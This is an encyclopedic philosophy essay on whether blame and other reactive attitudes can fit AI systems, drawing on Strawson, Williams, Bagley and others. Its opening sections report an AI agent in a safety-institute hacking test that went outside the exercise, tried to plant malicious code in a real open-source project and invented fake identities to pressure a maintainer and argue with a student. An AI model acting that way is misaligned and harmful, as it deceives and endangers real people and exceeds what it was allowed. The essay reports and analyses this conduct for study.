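# Whether reactive attitudes such as blame can apply to AI systems

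## What a reactive attitude is and when it is withheld

Reactive attitudes are emotional responses, such as resentment, indignation and gratitude, to the good or ill will people show in their actions. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson introduced the term in a 1962 lecture that philosophers of moral responsibility have argued over ever since. People hold one another to account largely through these responses. When someone resents a slight, for example, they treat the person responsible as having owed them better. Whether anyone can properly respond to an AI system in this way is a newer question, and an event in July 2026 raises it about a real case.

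The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Its staff deliberately gave the agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) internet access and switched off the safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, went well outside the exercise and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. The maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no real-world harm, but it adds that in several cases little more than human vigilance prevented the attempts from succeeding.

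*Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (SC Media) reports that a bystander, a student, also saw the danger. He warned the maintainer, then found two of the agent's accounts arguing against him in the public discussion. He did not realise he was dealing with an AI agent, and he began to doubt his finding until he ran the code in isolation and confirmed it. The agent replied to one warning, "I don't think your warning is fair". Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, says the agent sent this reply to the maintainer, but SC Media says the student raised the alarm.

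The maintainer could most easily justify anger at the institute's staff. UK AISI concedes that it opened the internet connection on purpose, had no monitoring built to watch the runs as they happened, and was too slow to reconsider these arrangements as models grew more capable. Resentment of its staff would be ordinary resentment of people who took less care than they owed to strangers. The people at Anthropic who trained the model are possible objects of the same kind of resentment. Anger at the agent is harder to justify. It produced the lies without being told to, but it is far from clear that anger at it is any better founded than anger at a burst pipe. The student's position is odder still, since any indignation he felt during the argument was directed at two people who did not exist.

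### Quality of will

Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) discusses determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including human choices. Philosophers he called optimists held that blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they regulate behaviour in desirable ways. Pessimists replied that this leaves out desert, and that people can deserve blame or punishment only if they have a kind of freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson proposed to set punishment aside temporarily and look at how people respond to one another in ordinary dealings.

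In his best-known example, a man treads on a woman's hand. The pain may be as sharp if he was trying to help her as if he acted in contempt of her, but only contempt would give her full cause for resentment. Similarly, she owes him gratitude for a benefit he meant her to have, but not for one that was a by-product of his other plans. In each case she is responding to the quality of his will, meaning the regard or disregard for others that his action expresses. How much regard she may demand depends on their relationship, such as whether they are friends, colleagues or strangers.

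Strawson grouped resentment, which the injured party feels, with indignation, which a third party feels on the victim's behalf, and with guilt or remorse, which wrongdoers feel about themselves. He thought that all of these have common roots in human nature, and that anyone who had one of them fully developed without a trace of the others would be "a moral idiot or a saint". This matters for AI systems because bad conduct is much easier to ascribe to them than a capacity for guilt.

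Blame is only one of the reactive attitudes. Strawson's own examples include love, forgiveness and hurt feelings. Later writers are largely responsible for the focus on blame, and Alvarez complains in *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and ‘The Problem of Blame’* that they have amplified some of his ideas into distortions.

Someone who is open to such feelings towards another person takes the participant stance, treating the other as a party to a relationship in which each can reproach the other. Strawson contrasted this with the objective attitude, in which one sees the other as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. The objective attitude can include fear, repulsion, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson wrote that one can fight or even negotiate with someone while taking this attitude, but can only pretend to reason with him. A nurse takes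 it towards a patient who hits out in delirium. She may also take it towards a sane but tiresome colleague, as a rest from being annoyed with him, though Strawson doubted that anyone could keep this up for long with a normal adult.

### Excuses and exemptions

Two different kinds of plea can lead people to stop resenting an injury. An excuse is a fact showing that a responsible agent acted without ill will on this occasion. For example, a passenger lands on someone's foot because the bus braked, or a driver scrapes a parked car to avoid a child. The injury is real, but on Paul Russell's account of excuses, the agent's quality of will is not objectionable. Others could still resent the passenger for a different act.

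An exemption is a fact showing that an agent is not a proper target of reactive attitudes, either in general or for the time being. Suppose a father with advanced dementia accuses his daughter of stealing his watch. He means what he says, but once she takes in his condition, she stops looking for a retort and starts thinking about how to calm him. Strawson's examples of temporary exemptions include great strain and post-hypnotic suggestion ("He wasn't himself"). His lasting exemptions include schizophrenia, compulsive behaviour, the complete lack of a moral sense, and being a child. Childhood shows that the line is not sharp. Parents treat a small child partly as a creature to train and partly as someone who can already take a reproach, and their scolding starts as a kind of rehearsal and gradually becomes real reproach.

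The agent in the AISI test has several possible excuses. It may have had no alternative, or none that it could see, because in some runs a faulty prompt led it to believe that no solution existed within the rules. UK AISI does not think this fully explains the agent's conduct, because in other runs it had the instructions it needed and still went outside the rules. Another possible excuse is that no one had told the agent to leave strangers alone. The institute's staff thought this instruction was unnecessary for a model with alignment training, which is meant to keep a model's conduct within what its makers intend.

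The most interesting plea is ignorance. When UK AISI published its account in August, it could not say how far the agent believed that it was in a fictional test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports a later repeat of the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. This would be a poor excuse from a human. A man who talks himself into believing that a gun is unloaded because he wants to pull the trigger shows little regard for the person in front of it. In the repeated exercise, however, the targets really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was true even though its reasoning was bad.

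An excuse matters only if the agent is one who could otherwise be blamed. Saying "he didn't know" treats someone as a person from whom others could have expected better had he known. If the agent is exempt from blame, as a two-year-old is, its ignorance is irrelevant.

Strawson insisted that exemptions do not rest on determinism. People adopt the objective attitude towards a deluded man because his delusions leave him unable to take part in ordinary relationships, not because his behaviour has causes. If determinism is true, everyone's behaviour has causes. So it seems that, on Strawson's terms, one cannot dismiss the question about AI by pointing out that a program's training and inputs cause everything it does. One has to name an incapacity, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have one that exempts them.

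### Three senses of responsibility

"Responsible" is ambiguous. In the 1990s the American philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability, and in 2011 David Shoemaker argued that a third sense, answerability, lies between them. One example illustrates all three. Ruth promises to water a neighbour's tomatoes during a heatwave but stays in to watch television instead, and the plants die.

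The neglect is attributable to Ruth if it shows something about her character, such as how little a promise matters to her. If an ambulance had taken her to hospital on the first day, the plants' deaths would reveal nothing about her character. She is answerable for the neglect if the neighbour can sensibly ask why she did it and expect to hear her reasons, which she may then defend or give up. She is accountable for it if the neighbour can properly resent what she did and expect an apology from her.

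One of these can be present without the others. Ruth may have a settled dislike of gardens that is as much a part of her as anything else, but have no reasons to give for it. Or suppose her seven-year-old son had made the promise. His neglect may well show what he is like, and he can tell the neighbour why he stayed indoors, but it would be a mistake for an adult to resent him as they would resent another adult.

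For the AI agent, attributability is the easiest of the three to support. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports a comparison from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's researchers restarted the run from a particular point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. The test conditions alone cannot explain so large a gap, so something about Mythos 5 must contribute to it. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, though they were less prominent. But a stable tendency is only a thin sort of character, because it need not express what the agent cares about, any more than a car's brakes pulling to the left expresses what the car cares about.

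Answerability is harder. Unlike a car, the model gives reasons, both when asked and in its own working. But the reasons are often bad, and the model may go ahead with an attack after giving an apparently decisive reason against it. It is therefore uncertain whether the model's answer to "why?" reports what led it to act. Accountability is harder still, because it involves resentment, and resentment involves a demand.

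### Blame as a demand

Strawson's list of exemptions doesn't explain why we should withhold resentment from the people on it. An excuse makes resentment inappropriate by showing that there was no ill will. But the father with dementia, or a cruel child, may show plenty of ill will, so their exemption needs a different explanation.

Gary Watson argued in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987) that blaming attitudes are incipient forms of communication. They express a demand for regard, which makes sense only if the person it is addressed to can understand it. Small children are exempt, however badly they behave, because they do not yet understand what others are asking of them. On this view, blame is second-personal. Its natural form is "How could you?", and the person blaming wants a reply that recognises the wrong. Strawson had already suggested something similar when he said that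 to ask for forgiveness is to acknowledge that one's attitude was such as others might properly resent, and to disown it for the future.

What "understand" requires is open to dispute. On a thin reading, the target has to follow the words and know what conduct is being demanded. On a thicker one, it must be able to see the demand as having a claim on it. The thicker the reading, the more of the worst people it exempts from blame. If someone has put himself so far outside ordinary morality that no moral demand can reach him, then his extreme evil excuses him. Watson saw this as a real difficulty for Strawson's theory once moral address is added to it. Michael McKenna takes up the problem in *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998), where he sets out to defend a Strawsonian position. Bernard Williams raised a related difficulty by asking what reason a person has to act on a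 consideration that he cares nothing about but that others blame him for ignoring.

Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), asked what anyone who makes such a demand must take for granted. In his example, which resembles Strawson's, a man is standing on another person's foot. The victim might point out that the pain is bad and that the man is well placed to end it. This reason would be just as good if an onlooker offered it. Alternatively, the victim might demand that the man get off. The demand gives him a different sort of reason, which depends on the victim's authority to make it, and it presupposes that he is competent to recognise that authority and act on it. A threat presupposes only that he would dislike what happens if he stays.

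The open-source maintainer clearly had the authority, since they decided what entered the project. The doubt concerns the agent's competence. UK AISI and GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, did not have to assume any competence in the agent to remove what it had left behind, but reproaching it would assume a great deal. On the surface, the agent took part in the kind of exchange that Watson and Darwall describe, since it answered a warning with a complaint about fairness. But the complaint was part of the deception, meant to get malicious code accepted, so it is poor evidence that the warning carried any moral weight with the agent. It is not evidence of incompetence either, because human swindlers make the same complaints and their victims are right to resent them.

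Some cases of blame are hard to explain as address. People blame the dead, and they silently blame the living, without expecting the target to learn of it. Calling such blame "incipient" communication fits silent blame fairly well but blame of the dead less well. Gratitude also fits the account badly, because a person who thanks a stranger is not demanding anything.

### Blame without anger

T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), gave an account of blame that requires no resentment. Suppose a woman learns that a close friend spent an evening entertaining acquaintances with cruel jokes about her. On Scanlon's view, she judges him blameworthy if she judges that his conduct shows something about his attitudes towards others that impairs the relations they can have with him. She blames him if she also revises her side of the friendship in the way the impairment makes appropriate, for example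 by ceasing to confide in him or to take pleasure in his successes. She may also be angry, but a very even-tempered person could blame him just as thoroughly without anger. Scanlon extended the account to strangers by appealing to a moral relationship, a basic mutual concern that he took to hold among rational beings simply because they are rational.

R. Jay Wallace has objected that Scanlon's account of blame as a change in a relationship leaves out the feeling that makes a response blame. The objection has some force, since a woman who quietly drops a friend because they have grown apart has also changed the relationship, but she doesn't blame her friend. Scanlon can answer that her change isn't based on a judgement about the friend's attitudes. Whether that answer is enough depends on how much of ordinary blame one thinks is feeling.

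Under Scanlon's definition, the maintainer could blame the AI agent without feeling any emotion towards it. But the agent's conduct must still reveal attitudes that impair a relationship. A rule that rejects contributions from unknown accounts does not by itself amount to blame, any more than throwing away a drill that gives off sparks does. If the agent has no attitudes, or was never in a position to have relations with anyone, the maintainer has only taken a precaution.

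### Whether blame is fitting, useful or felt

So far the question has been whether blame is fitting, that is, whether its target has the features that blame attributes to it. This is easily confused with whether blame does any good or whether people feel it. A parent may scold a toddler very effectively even though the toddler bore no one any ill will. A son's resentment of a father who died twenty years ago may be fitting even though it serves no purpose. Many people have sworn at a printer, but their anger doesn't show that the printer is a fitting target of blame.

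Even fitting blame may be inappropriate for other reasons. It can be hypocritical, when the critic has done the same thing, or so badly timed that it makes matters worse. These objections concern the critic or the timing, and the target is still just as blameworthy.

Strawson distinguished between blame being fitting and blame being useful. The pessimist in his essay protests that the efficacy of blame in regulating behaviour is "not even the right sort of basis" for the practice as people understand it, and Strawson thought the protest justified. He did not deny that blame has uses, but someone who blames only for its effects has already moved to the objective attitude and is managing the other person. Darwall likewise says that the desirability of holding someone responsible is the wrong kind of reason for doing so.

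Strawson separates whether a reactive attitude is fitting from whether people feel it less firmly. On whether it would be rational to give up reactive attitudes altogether, he replied that people have no such choice. The commitment to ordinary relationships is part of being human, and the whole framework "neither calls for, nor permits" a justification from outside. That reply is strong for human beings but does not carry over easily to machines, because people cannot choose whether to live among persons but can still decide how to regard software. Strawson allowed that if people did have a choice about the whole framework, they could make it rationally only by weighing the gains and losses to human life. A defender of useful blame might argue from this that, for AI systems, the gains and losses are all there is to discuss. But Strawson also held that people review particular cases within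 the framework, by its own standards of good will and capacity for ordinary relationships. An AI agent that lies to a stranger looks more like a new case of that sort than a reason to redesign the practice. If so, the question of what the agent is like has to be settled before the question of what blaming it would achieve.

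## Williams on the difference between appraising someone and blaming them

Bernard Williams (1929–2003), a British moral philosopher, thought that what an agent cares about limits what others can truthfully say when they blame it. He asked whether blame still makes sense when an agent behaves horribly but has no motive that could have led it to behave better. He had human beings in mind, but the question arises for any agent whose motives may differ from those of the people around it, including an AI system.

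### Internal and external reasons

Williams (1995), in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, starts from what must be true for a person to have a reason to do something. His answer is a condition that one can write as a formula. Let A be a person, X an action, and S the set of motivations that A actually has:

A has a reason to do X only if A could reach the conclusion to do X by a sound deliberative route from S.

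Williams called S the agent's motivational set and defined it broadly to include desires, evaluations, attitudes and projects. A woman's set includes her loyalty to her brother as well as her liking for coffee, so a reason that depends on S need not be selfish. Reasons that meet the condition are internal. An external reason would be one that A has regardless of A's motives, and Williams held that there are none.

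The condition is only a necessary one, though people often misread Williams on this point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006). Officially, at least, he did not claim that every sound route from S gives A a reason. The part that matters for blame is that A has no reason to do X if no sound route leads from S to X.

Williams took an example of a claim about external reasons from Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family press him to follow his father and grandfather into the army. They mean that he has a reason to join even if nothing he wants or cares about would lead him to, not that army life would suit him.

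Williams argued that external reasons do not exist. If someone has a reason, it must be possible for him to act for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain what he did. But people act only when one of their motives favours the action, or when they are misinformed and think that one does. An external reason would have to hold for a fully informed person with no such motive, so it could never explain anything he did.

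An externalist can reply that the man might come to see the reason, and that seeing it would give him the motive. Williams's defenders will ask how he came to see it. If he reasoned his way to it from what he already cared about, the reason was internal. If it took something like a religious conversion, they will doubt that the reason was his before the conversion. The externalist can still hold their view, but must accept that people have some reasons they would need a conversion to see.

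### What deliberation can correct

Sound deliberation can correct mistakes about facts. In Williams's example, a man who wants a drink of gin mistakes a glass of petrol for gin. He feels no reluctance to drink it, but he has an internal reason not to, because he would be reluctant if he knew what it was. Deliberation can also correct bad logic and make up for a failure of imagination. Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, imagines someone who has no wish to take up bird-watching but also has an internal reason to do so, because she would find it worthwhile if she attended to what it involves and how it would fit with her other interests.

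Williams held that deliberation can correct a person's factual beliefs and reasoning, but not their ends. Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams’ Relativism of Distance*, explains that any agent has an interest, by their own lights, in getting facts and reasoning right, but Williams did not assume that every agent has a similar interest in being prudent or moral. If he had built concern for others into the idea of sound deliberation, everyone would have had a reason to be kind by definition, and the distinction between internal and external reasons would have disappeared.

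Imagination makes it hard to distinguish drawing out what someone already cares about from giving them something new to care about, because it can produce entirely new desires. Bagley discusses a case invented by the philosopher Michael Smith, in which someone imagines a lawn with exactly 1,346,117 blades of grass and immediately wants there to be one. It would be absurd to say that she had a reason to want this all along. Williams recognised the problem and suggested that a new conclusion still expresses the agent's own reasons if a well-informed adviser, guided by the agent's own wants and interests, could lead the agent to it openly and truthfully. A pill or a blow to the head would not count, even if it produced the same conclusion. But Williams did not work this out in detail, and the distinction remains vague.

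How far this threatens morality depends on what people actually care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank robber who claims that leaving banks alone would achieve nothing he cares about. He is probably wrong, because most robbers want to belong to a society and to be loved and admired, and these wants will usually give them a reason to stop. A robber who had no such wants would have no reason to stop, even if other people had many reasons to stop him.

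Kant thought that correct deliberation would bring any rational agent to the demands of morality, whatever else it wanted. Williams classed this as a limiting case of his own view, because the deliberation still starts from the agent's existing motivations (S), but he did not believe Kant had shown that it leads every rational agent to morality.

### The man who is not nice to his wife

Williams applied the formula to a man who is not nice to his wife. Suppose a friend tells him that he has a reason to treat her better. The friend may well be right. The husband may not have noticed how unhappy she is, he may want a peaceful house and not realise that his coldness causes the rows, or he may love her underneath his irritation. In each case he has a reason that he could discover by thinking.

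But suppose instead that he knows she is unhappy, the rows do not bother him, and he has no buried affection for her. When the friend says "But she's your wife", he answers that he doesn't care, and he is right about himself. He cannot reason soundly from his motivational set to treating her better, so by the formula he has no reason to do so. He is what Williams called a hard case, someone whose motives give him no way of reasoning to the consideration that others blame him for ignoring.

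None of this requires the friend to think better of him. As Fricker reads the example, one may still tell him, and anyone else, that he is a heartless, unfeeling man. This is an appraisal: it describes what he is like, and his indifference makes it true. If the friend had hoped to find some affection in him and found none, the word "heartless" would be all the more accurate. But the same discovery would defeat the claim that he had a reason to act otherwise, because that claim is about what his own concerns could have led him to do.

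So one can appraise someone without claiming that he had a reason to act differently, but blame seems to need both the appraisal and the claim. Williams held that to blame someone is to treat him as a person who had a reason to do the right thing but did not do it. Someone who merely has a low opinion of the husband does not treat him this way. The distinction also matters for judgements about people of the distant past, whose cruelty one may recognise without being sure that one can blame them for it.

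Williams saw that the distinction creates a problem, which he stated in a passage that Gardner quotes in *Why Blame?* People think they can blame a man for neglecting his wife even if he has no motive to be concerned about her. If blame always implies a reason, it must imply an external one in this case. And if there are no external reasons, something is wrong with blame.

### The externalist's answer

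The simplest solution is to say that the husband has a reason to be kind, whatever he cares about. The legal philosopher John Gardner does this. He believes that there are external reasons, though in this essay he assumes so without argument. He adds that much blame doesn't require them. For example, we say "You only have yourself to blame for missing the last train home" to someone who wanted to catch the train. That is true, but the husband had no comparable desire, so Gardner must rely on his assumption in that case.

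R. Jay Wallace argues that hard cases have reasons that do not depend on their motives. He claims that to resent a wrong is to assume the wrongdoer had a reason not to commit it, and that resentment can be appropriate even when the wrongdoer is a hard case.

Bagley disputes the step about hard cases. He agrees that people are often right to be angry with them, but he thinks this anger is really addressed to third parties or to the angry person themselves, as condemnation or defiance. He thinks one could equally say that hard cases deserve resentment because they lack reasons they ought to have. Wallace's argument won't persuade anyone who already doubts that resenting a hard case is appropriate, while those who are sure it is will find Bagley's redescription of the anger strained.

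The externalist gains less than one might expect. Even if the husband has a conclusive external reason, and we can truly tell him so, he is no nearer to seeing it. If his wife's blame is a demand that he recognise what he has done, she is still demanding something he cannot give, however much he thinks about it. Bagley therefore sets aside the question of whether all reasons are internal, since he finds blame puzzling either way.

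Skorupski (2009), in *Internal Reasons and the Scope of Blame*, also suggests that Williams's question about the scope of blame need not start from the model Williams often used to present his thesis, and that this model is not the best starting point. On the model, which goes back to David Hume, reasons for action depend on desires. Many philosophers find it unconvincing. If Skorupski is right, refuting Hume is not enough to dismiss the husband's case.

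### Proleptic blame

Williams did not conclude that people should give up blaming one another. He thought blaming someone can help give them the reason that the blamer assumes they already have, and he called this blame's proleptic mechanism. Prolepsis means treating something as already so when it is not yet so. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, gives the example of a parent who hands a not very reliable teenager the car keys and says "I trust you", hoping the trust will make him trustworthy.

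Tsai explains how blame can work in the same way. A man barges into a colleague's office without knocking. He attaches no importance to privacy, but he wants the respect of people he respects, including hers. She blames him, speaking as if he had had a reason to knock. From her anger he learns that she expects him to knock and will think less of him if he barges in again. Since he wants her good opinion, he now has a motive to knock. By Williams's formula he can now have a reason to knock as well, and she helped give it to him by assuming he already had it.

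Williams admitted that there is something false in this. To blame the man is roughly to tell him that he had a reason to act otherwise, which "in a direct sense" may not have been true, though "in a way" it has become true since. Advice avoids this problem because it concerns what to do next, so an adviser who changes what someone cares about can make her own advice correct. Blame concerns a past act, and what the man comes to care about later can't change what he cared about when he acted.

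However, it is odd to say that the man's reason is altogether new. He wanted his colleague's respect before he opened the door, and she would have disapproved then too. If someone had warned him, he would have knocked, just as the man with the petrol would have put down his glass. So it seems that he had a reason to knock at the time and failed to see it, although he had no reason that concerned privacy.

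### Whether one may still blame the husband

Commentators disagree about whether others may blame the husband. On Fricker's reading of Williams, people with a personal stake, including the wife, may resent and blame him even though he had no reason to be kinder. Ng (2022), in *Blame Without Reasons*, instead reads Williams as allowing blame only in relation to reasons that the person blamed might have had proleptically.

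Williams's wording mostly favours Ng. When he says that we can blame the neglectful husband, he inserts "we may think", and he is setting up a problem about blame at the time. On his account, blaming someone involves thinking that they had a reason. He also writes that the presence of deliberative reasons, or the appropriateness of "focussed blame" (blame of a particular person for a particular act), can "fall off" in one direction or another. It would be strange to mention the two together if focused blame were just as appropriate without such reasons. And he describes the proleptic mechanism as working through a disposition to want other people's respect, which some people may not have.

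On this evidence, a friend can still blame a husband who is indifferent to his wife but wants the friend's respect. Blame seems not to apply to a husband who is indifferent to both, although "fall off" suggests that this is a matter of degree. None of these remarks implies that the wife would be wrong to be angry. Fricker has good grounds for saying that we can still appraise such a husband harshly, and if "blame" includes appraisal combined with anger, she and Ng may have little left to disagree about. Williams's text does not support focused blame of a man whom nothing could bring to see the point.

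Ng finds Williams's strategy unconvincing because people ordinarily blame more widely than it allows. She proposes understanding blame as a practice with no necessary connection to reasons. One could then accept Williams's thesis about reasons and still blame the husband. But it seems one could then no longer explain what is wrong with blaming a creature that could never have grasped the point, at least not by saying that it had no reason to act otherwise.

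### Where the wish for respect falls short

Proleptic blame of this kind has no effect on a person who cares neither about the wrong nor about anyone's opinion of him. Tsai reserves the term "hard case" for such a person. A husband who is merely indifferent to his wife is not necessarily a hard case.

Even when the mechanism works, it may not produce what the blamer hoped for. Bagley describes someone who wants to be the sort of person the school's star quarterback would admire. If the quarterback disapproves of something, the admirer has a reason not to do it, but his reason is only the disapproval. The result is familiar from apologies such as "If I'd known it bothered you so much, I wouldn't have done it". The speaker offers to stop upsetting the other person but does not concede that there was anything to be upset about.

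Bagley thinks the wish for respect is in this way uncomfortably close to fear. He compares it to a scene in the film *The Big Lebowski* in which Walter Sobchak smashes up a car to teach a boy that stealing from him and his friend was a bad idea. Walter does not care why the boy leaves him alone in future. Bagley calls this kind of blame punitive, and he says the same of blame that relies on the wish for esteem.

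Tsai accepts that the result is morally second best, but he compares it to raising children. A child who shares his toys to avoid a time-out may, with practice, come to share them because it is fair, and Tsai expects adults to improve in much the same gradual way. The comparison is plausible, but it does not establish that adults improve this way, and it is easy to think of adults who have behaved well in company for decades only to avoid the consequences of behaving badly.

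Tsai is more worried about the pressure involved. If the man who barged in already values privacy, his colleague's anger only reminds him of something he accepts. If he doesn't, her anger works by implying that he will lose her respect, which has the structure of a threat. Tsai does not say that such blame is coercion. A mugger makes his threat explicit, whereas "Comply with my moral expectations or lose my respect" would probably not work if said aloud. But the unspoken version can be hard to resist, because people's self-worth depends partly on the respect of others. Tsai imagines two friends who disagree about where to eat. If one says that he will go hungry rather than eat fast food, he is being manipulative. Saying that he will lose respect for his friend for choosing it is also manipulative, and more hurtful.

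Tsai acknowledges in blame's defence that pure argument rarely moves anyone, and that a person who objects to a friend's homophobic joke in front of others may suffer socially for taking the friend seriously. He still concludes that some unease should remain, and that it should be greatest when blame succeeds in changing someone whose values were very different from the blamer's. Williams had placed blame somewhere between coercion and "full deliberative co-operation". On Tsai's account, it moves closer to coercion the less the two parties have in common.

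### Bagley's dilemma

Many people who blame want more than compliance. The wife wants her husband to see that he has treated her badly and to regret it for that reason. This is addressed blame, which Bagley thinks is distinguished by emotional engagement and hostility. The person who blames cares whether the offender sees the point and is hurt when he does not. Without the hostility, she would only be distressed by his behaviour and anxious to put it right.

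Bagley argues that it is hard to find an offender towards whom both elements are appropriate. If the offender would see the point by deliberating soundly, he went wrong through ignorance, confusion or weakness of will. He needs information or help with self-control, and hostility is unnecessary. If he would not see it, he is a hard case, and addressing him is futile. Anyone who still cared about his recognition would give him a kind of power over them, so contempt or withdrawal would be more fitting.

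To the objection that people are often angry about mere carelessness, Bagley replies that they are angry because they suspect it shows how little they matter. If someone breaks an important promise when she is plainly exhausted, her friend can forgive her fairly easily. The friend will be angrier if she breaks it deliberately, even though a deliberate breach looks less like a mistake in her thinking. Blaming her for not having taken more care does not help, because it raises the same question about that failure, namely whether she would have seen the need for care if she had thought about it.

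Bagley's claim about hard cases is more open to doubt. A daughter may still want her father to admit his guilt even though she knows he will never be able to, and it isn't obvious that she demeans herself by wanting this. Bagley can reply that her blame is understandable but no longer fits its target, or that she has not really given up on her father. But if he gives the second reply in every such case, it is hard to see what would count against his claim.

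### Howards End and indeterminate reasons

Bagley's solution is to deny that every offender is of one kind or the other. There may be no definite answer to whether someone *would* see the point by deliberating. Williams's formula concerns only what a person *could* conclude, and one person may be able to reason soundly to several conflicting conclusions.

The main example comes from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Margaret Schlegel asks her husband, Henry Wilcox, to let her sister Helen spend a last night in England at a cottage that had belonged to his first wife. Helen has had a lover, and Henry refuses. But he had a mistress during his first marriage, and Margaret has forgiven him for it. She seizes his hands and demands that he see the connection between his affair and Helen's, calling him "criminally muddled". He stammers that the two cases are different, but cannot at first say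 how. Then he accuses her of attempting blackmail and refuses again. Margaret lets go of his hands, no longer angry, and when she next sees him she tells him she intends to leave.

Bagley thinks that until Henry answers, there is no fact about what his values require of him. He values his authority and his family's standing, but he is also in many ways a humane man, and none of these commitments is very precise. To explain what this means for his reasons, Bagley borrows an idea from the philosophy of language. A vague word such as "bald" can be made precise in various acceptable ways. Someone who counts as bald on all of them is definitely bald, someone who counts as bald on none is definitely not, and for people in between there is no definite answer. In the same way, one can spell out a person's values in more detail in various acceptable ways. A consideration then stands in one of three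 relations to the person:

- It is definitely a reason for him if it counts as one on every acceptable way of spelling out his values.
- It is definitely not a reason for him if it counts as one on none of them. With respect to this consideration he is a hard case.
- It is indeterminate whether it is a reason for him if it counts as one on some of them and not on others.

People whose values are indeterminate usually respond to a situation before settling what they value, and then try to make sense of the response, as an improvising musician plays a phrase and builds on it. Henry recoils from what Margaret says, and he makes sense of this by deciding that the question is about his rights over his own property. Bagley says that there was no earlier truth about his values for Henry to misrepresent, so this is not a rationalisation, though readers may take it for one. If the evening light had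 fallen differently on Margaret's face, Henry might have given way, and that response would have been just as true to him.

This gives proleptic blame a different basis from the wish for respect. By blaming Henry, Margaret makes him decide where he stands, and it matters to her that he decides on the merits of what she says. She has reason to care about his answer because he could see her point, and reason to be hostile because he could also reject it without any failure of reasoning. Bagley calls her blame both an invitation and a warning. Williams came close to this view when he wrote that in blaming someone we hope he would decide differently if he thought again, with our blame now among his considerations. Bagley adds that we also fear he would not.

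Most cases are less dramatic. Ruth, who let her neighbour's tomatoes die, obviously had a reason to keep her promise. On Bagley's account, the neighbour has grounds to be angry only if the lapse raises doubt about how much such promises matter to Ruth.

Much depends on whether Henry's values are indeterminate or only unknown, perhaps even to Henry. If there was always a fact about what sound deliberation would lead him to, he was either mistaken or a hard case, and the dilemma returns. Bagley's evidence is that Henry is at first lost for words and that we can easily imagine the scene going differently. But we would expect both if Henry had simply not yet found out what he thought. Bagley also argues that any rules for spelling out values would have to be implausibly strict to leave each person with only one acceptable result. This is a better reason than the scene provides, but it makes indeterminacy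 likely in general without showing that Henry's values are indeterminate.

### Whether an open question justifies hostility

De Mesel (2020), in *Addressed Blame and Hostility*, accepts most of this but denies that it explains why Margaret is hostile. Someone can be ready to oppose a person without yet opposing him. De Mesel is ready to oppose anyone who might hurt his daughter, but that does not justify hostility towards people who have not hurt her. Margaret's lack of a reason to respond warmly also does not give her a reason to respond with hostility, since she could do neither. And if she thinks that Henry's values may turn out to be bad, she must also think that they may turn out to be acceptable. It is hard to see why the first possibility should make her hostile when the second does not make her friendly.

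De Mesel therefore proposes that Margaret is making an accusation. She believes that Henry's conduct expresses values that make their marriage impossible, and this belief justifies her hostility. But she is not yet certain, and because she still cares about him she gives him the chance to answer, much as an accused person has the chance to appeal. It makes sense for her to be emotionally engaged only while she is uncertain, so her hostility, which is a form of engagement, ends once she is certain. This fits the tone of the scene better than Bagley's account does, because "Stupid, hypocritical, cruel" does not sound like part of an open question.

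Bagley might be able to meet the objection by explaining Margaret's hostility and her addressing Henry separately. Margaret could be hostile because Henry's refusal has already shown ill will, and she could address him because it is still open whether the ill will comes from his settled values. De Mesel considers a version of this and rejects it, mainly because Margaret does not say that she is unsure of anything and because she accuses Henry of a whole pattern of bad behaviour. But these reasons concern one speech in one novel, and they do not show that other people's anger could not have both sources.

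De Mesel's own account also has a gap. He says Margaret believes Henry has no sound deliberative route to recognising what he has done. Many people think the same is true of psychopaths and that hostile blame of them is unjustified, so De Mesel has to explain how Henry differs. He answers that Henry has refused to see the connection, whereas a psychopath is unable to see it. But if no sound deliberation could have brought Henry to see it, it is unclear what he refused to do. Bagley can say that Henry had a route to seeing it and took another. De Mesel says instead that Margaret holds Henry partly responsible for his values. This raises the question of how Henry came by those values, and whether he ever had others that would have allowed him to choose differently.

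## Judging people of the distant past

How people came by their values matters even more when they lived long ago, because they took many of those values from societies in which hardly anyone questioned them. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams thought that we have reason "to stand back from judging the past", at least when it is remote enough, a view he called the relativism of distance. This goes further than his doubts about blaming the husband who neglects his wife, whom we can still call heartless. Williams thought that for some people of the past, even that kind of appraisal is out of place.

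### Real and notional confrontation

Relativists commonly hold that each culture's values are right for that culture. Williams thought this view always comes too early or too late. Before two societies meet, neither needs an opinion of the other. Once they have met, they have to work out how to deal with each other, and saying that each is right by its own standards no longer helps. He also rejected what he called vulgar relativism, the argument that it is wrong to judge other societies because "right" only means "right for a given society". The argument contradicts itself, because the "wrong" in its conclusion is supposed to hold for everyone.

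Williams claimed only that there are some judgements about past people that we need not make, not that their values were right for them. He identified those judgements by distinguishing real from notional confrontation. Two moral outlooks are in real confrontation if people who hold one of them could adopt the other, and in notional confrontation if they could not.

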